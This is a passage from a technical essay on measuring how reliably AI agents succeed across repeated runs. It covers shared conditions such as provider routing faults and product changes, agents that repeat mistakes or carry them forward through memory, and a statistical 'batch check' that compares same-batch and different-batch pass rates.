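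The cycles may be smaller than this suggests. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten independent answers would have a variance of about 0.0068 by chance alone. The published strengths of the cycles imply a total variance of about 0.0069, so almost none of it would come from real differences between time points. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran a research agent built on GPT-4.1 over five days, including a weekend, and also found stable average results. The API responded faster at the weekend, and two of the weekdays had four and five failed runs, which the paper treats as normal fluctuation.

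A large cycle in p would make short tests very misleading. If p swung between 0.86 and 1.0 over a week, an evaluator would find a pass^20 of about 5% by testing only in the worst hours and 100% by testing only in the best. Runs of a job scheduled for the same hour every night would share a lasting condition, while requests spread over the whole week would meet changing conditions.

### Faults that stay with a user

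Provider faults can also be shared conditions, and they may affect some users far more than others. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong type of server, where the answers were worse. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users in that period had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Some had many, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same server.

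Suppose each user sends 20 requests, and 16% of all requests go to the wrong servers throughout. If the system picked a server independently for each request, 3% of users would avoid the wrong servers entirely. If it kept each user on the server that took their first request, 84% would avoid them and the other 16% would get a wrong server every time. Real routing was between these extremes. Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

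A company can also get a different agent while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from spring 2026 to three changes in the product around the model:

- From 4 March to 7 April, Claude Code by default told the models to reason less before answering.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug affected sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session.
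- From 16 to 20 April, a new line in the system prompt limited the length of the model's messages. In a later test, removing lines one at a time, one evaluation showed a 3% drop from the change.

None of these changes affected the API, so an evaluator testing the same model there would have missed all three. The idle-session bug shows that both kinds of dependence can occur together. A session changed when the user returned after a break, and every later turn had the same fault. A drop in p from 0.95 to 0.92 would look minor in a benchmark average, but it would cut pass^20 from 36% to 19%.

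InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were using different builds from the public ones, and that its evaluations were too narrow to detect the 3% drop. Stella Laurenzo's outside audit of 6,852 session files found that Claude had moved from researching a problem first towards editing code first. The symptoms she reports are similar to those in Anthropic's account, which doesn't confirm all of her claims.

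### Agents that repeat their mistakes

Agents often make the same mistake every time they attempt a task. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) analysed 8,000 runs by four models. Agents that took similar steps in every run were usually right, but not on hard tasks. There were 61 pairings of a model and a hard task in which the model behaved consistently. The check marked 52 of them as wrong, and a manual review judged about 70% of the 52 to be real errors. In such cases p is close to zero, so the runs can still be independent once the task is fixed. But for a customer who doesn't know p, the first failure is strong evidence that the second attempt will also fail.

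*SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports three runs per model on an expense reimbursement task. Doubao scored 0.10 in all three runs, while Qwen scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. Three runs are too few to establish the paper's suggestion that Doubao's failure is deterministic, because a model that fails 80% of the time would still fail three runs in a row about half the time.

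Memory can make a mistake spread to later encounters. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how this could happen:

1. An agent draws a wrong rule from past runs and stores it.
2. The rule leads it to act wrongly on later tasks.
3. The agent stores the records of those tasks and later draws new rules from them, which can contain the same error.

Deleting the original rule doesn't end the cycle, because the records it influenced remain. The associations the paper finds between earlier and later rules fit this account, but they don't prove that the old rules caused the new ones.

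The same paper's experiments show that the effect of memory on p depends on the model. They compared agents that stored only records of past runs with agents that also stored rules. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, adding rules lowered Llama-4-Scout's pass rate on new tasks from 20% to 7% but raised Gemma-4-31B's from 52% to 56%. Each company's agent builds up its own memory, so two companies that start with the same agent can end up with different values of p, and each value can change during the year.

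*DeepEdu-F* (2026) counted related failures in a 500-task run by an agent that keeps a list of lessons. Of its 142 failures, 115 were similar to at least one later failure, and 17 were similar to at least 20. The lessons didn't prevent similar mistakes. The count is weaker evidence that one failure causes another, since an agent that is bad at one kind of task would produce many similar failures even without a memory.

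### What one batch of test runs can support

Runs are exchangeable if the probability of a sequence of passes and failures doesn't depend on its order. Independent runs with the same p are exchangeable. So are runs that all use one randomly chosen prompt template, even though the template makes their results correlated.

The estimate C(c,k)/C(n,k) is unbiased whenever the runs are exchangeable, even if they are not independent. Every group of k runs then has the same probability of all passing, and the average of the estimate equals that probability. For their variance formulas, Milletarì and Kundu also assume that runs are independent once the task's p is fixed and that the agent has a single fixed configuration.

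The estimate refers to the probability that k runs made under the conditions of the test batch all pass. In the template example, when an evaluator makes 20 runs with one randomly chosen template, either every run passes or each run passes with probability 0.9, depending on the template. Over many such evaluations the estimates average 56%, which is right for companies that each keep one template. For a company whose template changes at every encounter, the correct figure is 36%, so the estimate is 20 points too high on average. More runs with the same template don't remove this error, because they only make the estimate for that template more precise.

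| Conditions in deployment | What to estimate | Chance of 20 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Each company keeps one randomly chosen template | Pass^20 within each template, averaged over templates | 56% |
| Every encounter has a freshly chosen template | The chance that 20 runs with 20 separately chosen templates all pass | 36% |
| Every series has 18 encounters at p = 1.0 and two at 0.5 | The product of the pass rates under each condition | 25% |

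If p changes during the test, the runs aren't exchangeable. Suppose p is 1.0 for the first 18 of 20 runs and 0.5 for the last two, perhaps because the agent's memory fills up. The estimate of pass^10 then averages 56%, but the first ten runs always pass, while the last ten have only a 25% chance of all passing. An evaluator should record the time and order of the runs and check whether failures cluster near the end.

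### The batch check

To find out whether a condition matters, the evaluator can make several batches of runs of the same task, changing the condition between batches but not within them. Let p_b be the pass probability in batch b. Two runs from the same batch both pass with probability p_b², which averages to the mean of p_b² over batches. Two runs from separately chosen batches both pass with a probability equal to the square of the mean of p_b. The mean of the squares minus the square of the mean is the variance, so

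rate at which same-batch pairs pass − rate at which different-batch pairs pass = variance of p between batches

Suppose an evaluator runs one task 20 times on each of five days and gets 20, 20, 19, 20 and 11 passes, or 90% overall.

- Each day has 190 pairs of runs, so there are 950 same-day pairs. Both runs passed in 190 + 190 + 171 + 190 + 55 = 796 of them, or 83.8%.
- There are ten ways to choose two days and 400 pairs of runs for each, so there are 4,000 different-day pairs. Both runs passed in 3,209 of them, or 80.2%.

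The difference is 3.6 points, or 0.036. Its square root is 0.19, so on a given day p typically differs from its average by about 19 points. To check whether chance could explain the difference, the evaluator can shuffle the 100 results among the five days many times and recompute it each time. Fewer than one shuffle in 100,000 would give a difference as large, because nine of the ten failures fell on one day.

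The estimated chance of 20 successes is 60% if a customer's 20 encounters all fall on one day, since three of the five days had no failures, but about 12% (0.9^20) if they fall on 20 different days. Five days is very little data for either estimate, since both depend on how often a day like the fifth occurs.

At k = 2, the effect depends only on the variance, but for larger k, two distributions of p with the same average and variance can give different scores. The templates with p = 1.0 and 0.9 give a pass^20 of 56%, while a beta distribution with the same average and variance gives 50%. If each batch has at least k runs, the evaluator can avoid this problem by computing the unbiased estimate in each batch and averaging over batches.

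A small difference in pair rates can mean a large difference in pass^k. In the template example, both runs pass in 90.5% of same-batch pairs and 90.25% of different-batch pairs, but the pass^20 scores are 56% and 36%. With 20 batches of 20 runs of a single task, a shuffle test at the 5% level would detect the difference in pair rates about 80% of the time. On a benchmark, the evaluator can make small effects easier to detect by running every task in every batch and averaging the per-task differences.

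A few precautions keep the result interpretable:

- Each batch should be short enough that the condition stays the same within it. If every batch contains the same mix of good and bad hours, same-batch pairs pass slightly less often than different-batch pairs, and the difference becomes negative. A small negative value can also be chance.
- The batches show only the effect of what varied between them. Runs on different days with one template don't measure how much the template matters.
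- If each task runs on only one day, the evaluator can't separate hard tasks from bad days.

### The gap as a diagnostic

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* models each run as a path through states such as planning and calling a tool, ending in success or failure. It also proves that if k trials share a hidden condition and are otherwise independent, pass^k is at least p^k and pass@k is at most 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the overall success rate. For k of 2 or more, both bounds are exact only if the condition doesn't affect the success probability. The paper's examples of hidden conditions are a common prompt template, the state of a cache and the difficulty of the task.

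The paper uses this result as a diagnostic. The evaluator estimates pass^k and subtracts the estimated success rate raised to the power k. A large positive gap suggests that the trials aren't independent draws from one process, in which case the evaluator should look for the cause before using the formulas for independent trials.

The diagnostic can mislead in two ways. On a benchmark, differences between tasks alone can produce a large gap, as with GPT-4o on τ-bench. For a single task tested in one batch, the gap can never be positive, because the unbiased estimate never exceeds the plug-in estimate (c/n)^k. The diagnostic therefore misses a template that affects all the runs equally. The batch check avoids both problems by comparing runs of the same task under different conditions. At k = 2, its result equals the gap the paper describes, computed for one task.

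The theorem also does not cover changes in conditions within the series, which lower the all-of-k probability. The paper tested its claims about correlated trials on simulated data and left modeling this correlation to future work.

### Measurements still missing

Existing studies each cover part of the problem. Chauvin and colleagues detected changes in models but didn't measure success rates. Tschisgale and Wulff measured scores over time, but only on one physics question that needed no tools. Rabanser and colleagues varied the wording, the data format and the reliability of the tools, but compared only average success rates. None of these studies compares pairs of agent runs from the same batch with pairs from different batches, so the size of the effect on pass^k for a deployed agent is still unknown.

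They also do not show which direction of dependence is more common in practice. A long-lived prompt template raises the score above p^k, while regular bad periods lower it below p^k, and one company may have both. Deployment logs that record each customer's encounters in order could be used to find out.

The batch check can be done without extra runs. On a benchmark with 20 runs per task, such as Thinkingbox, evaluators could run every task twice on each of ten days instead of doing all 20 runs together.
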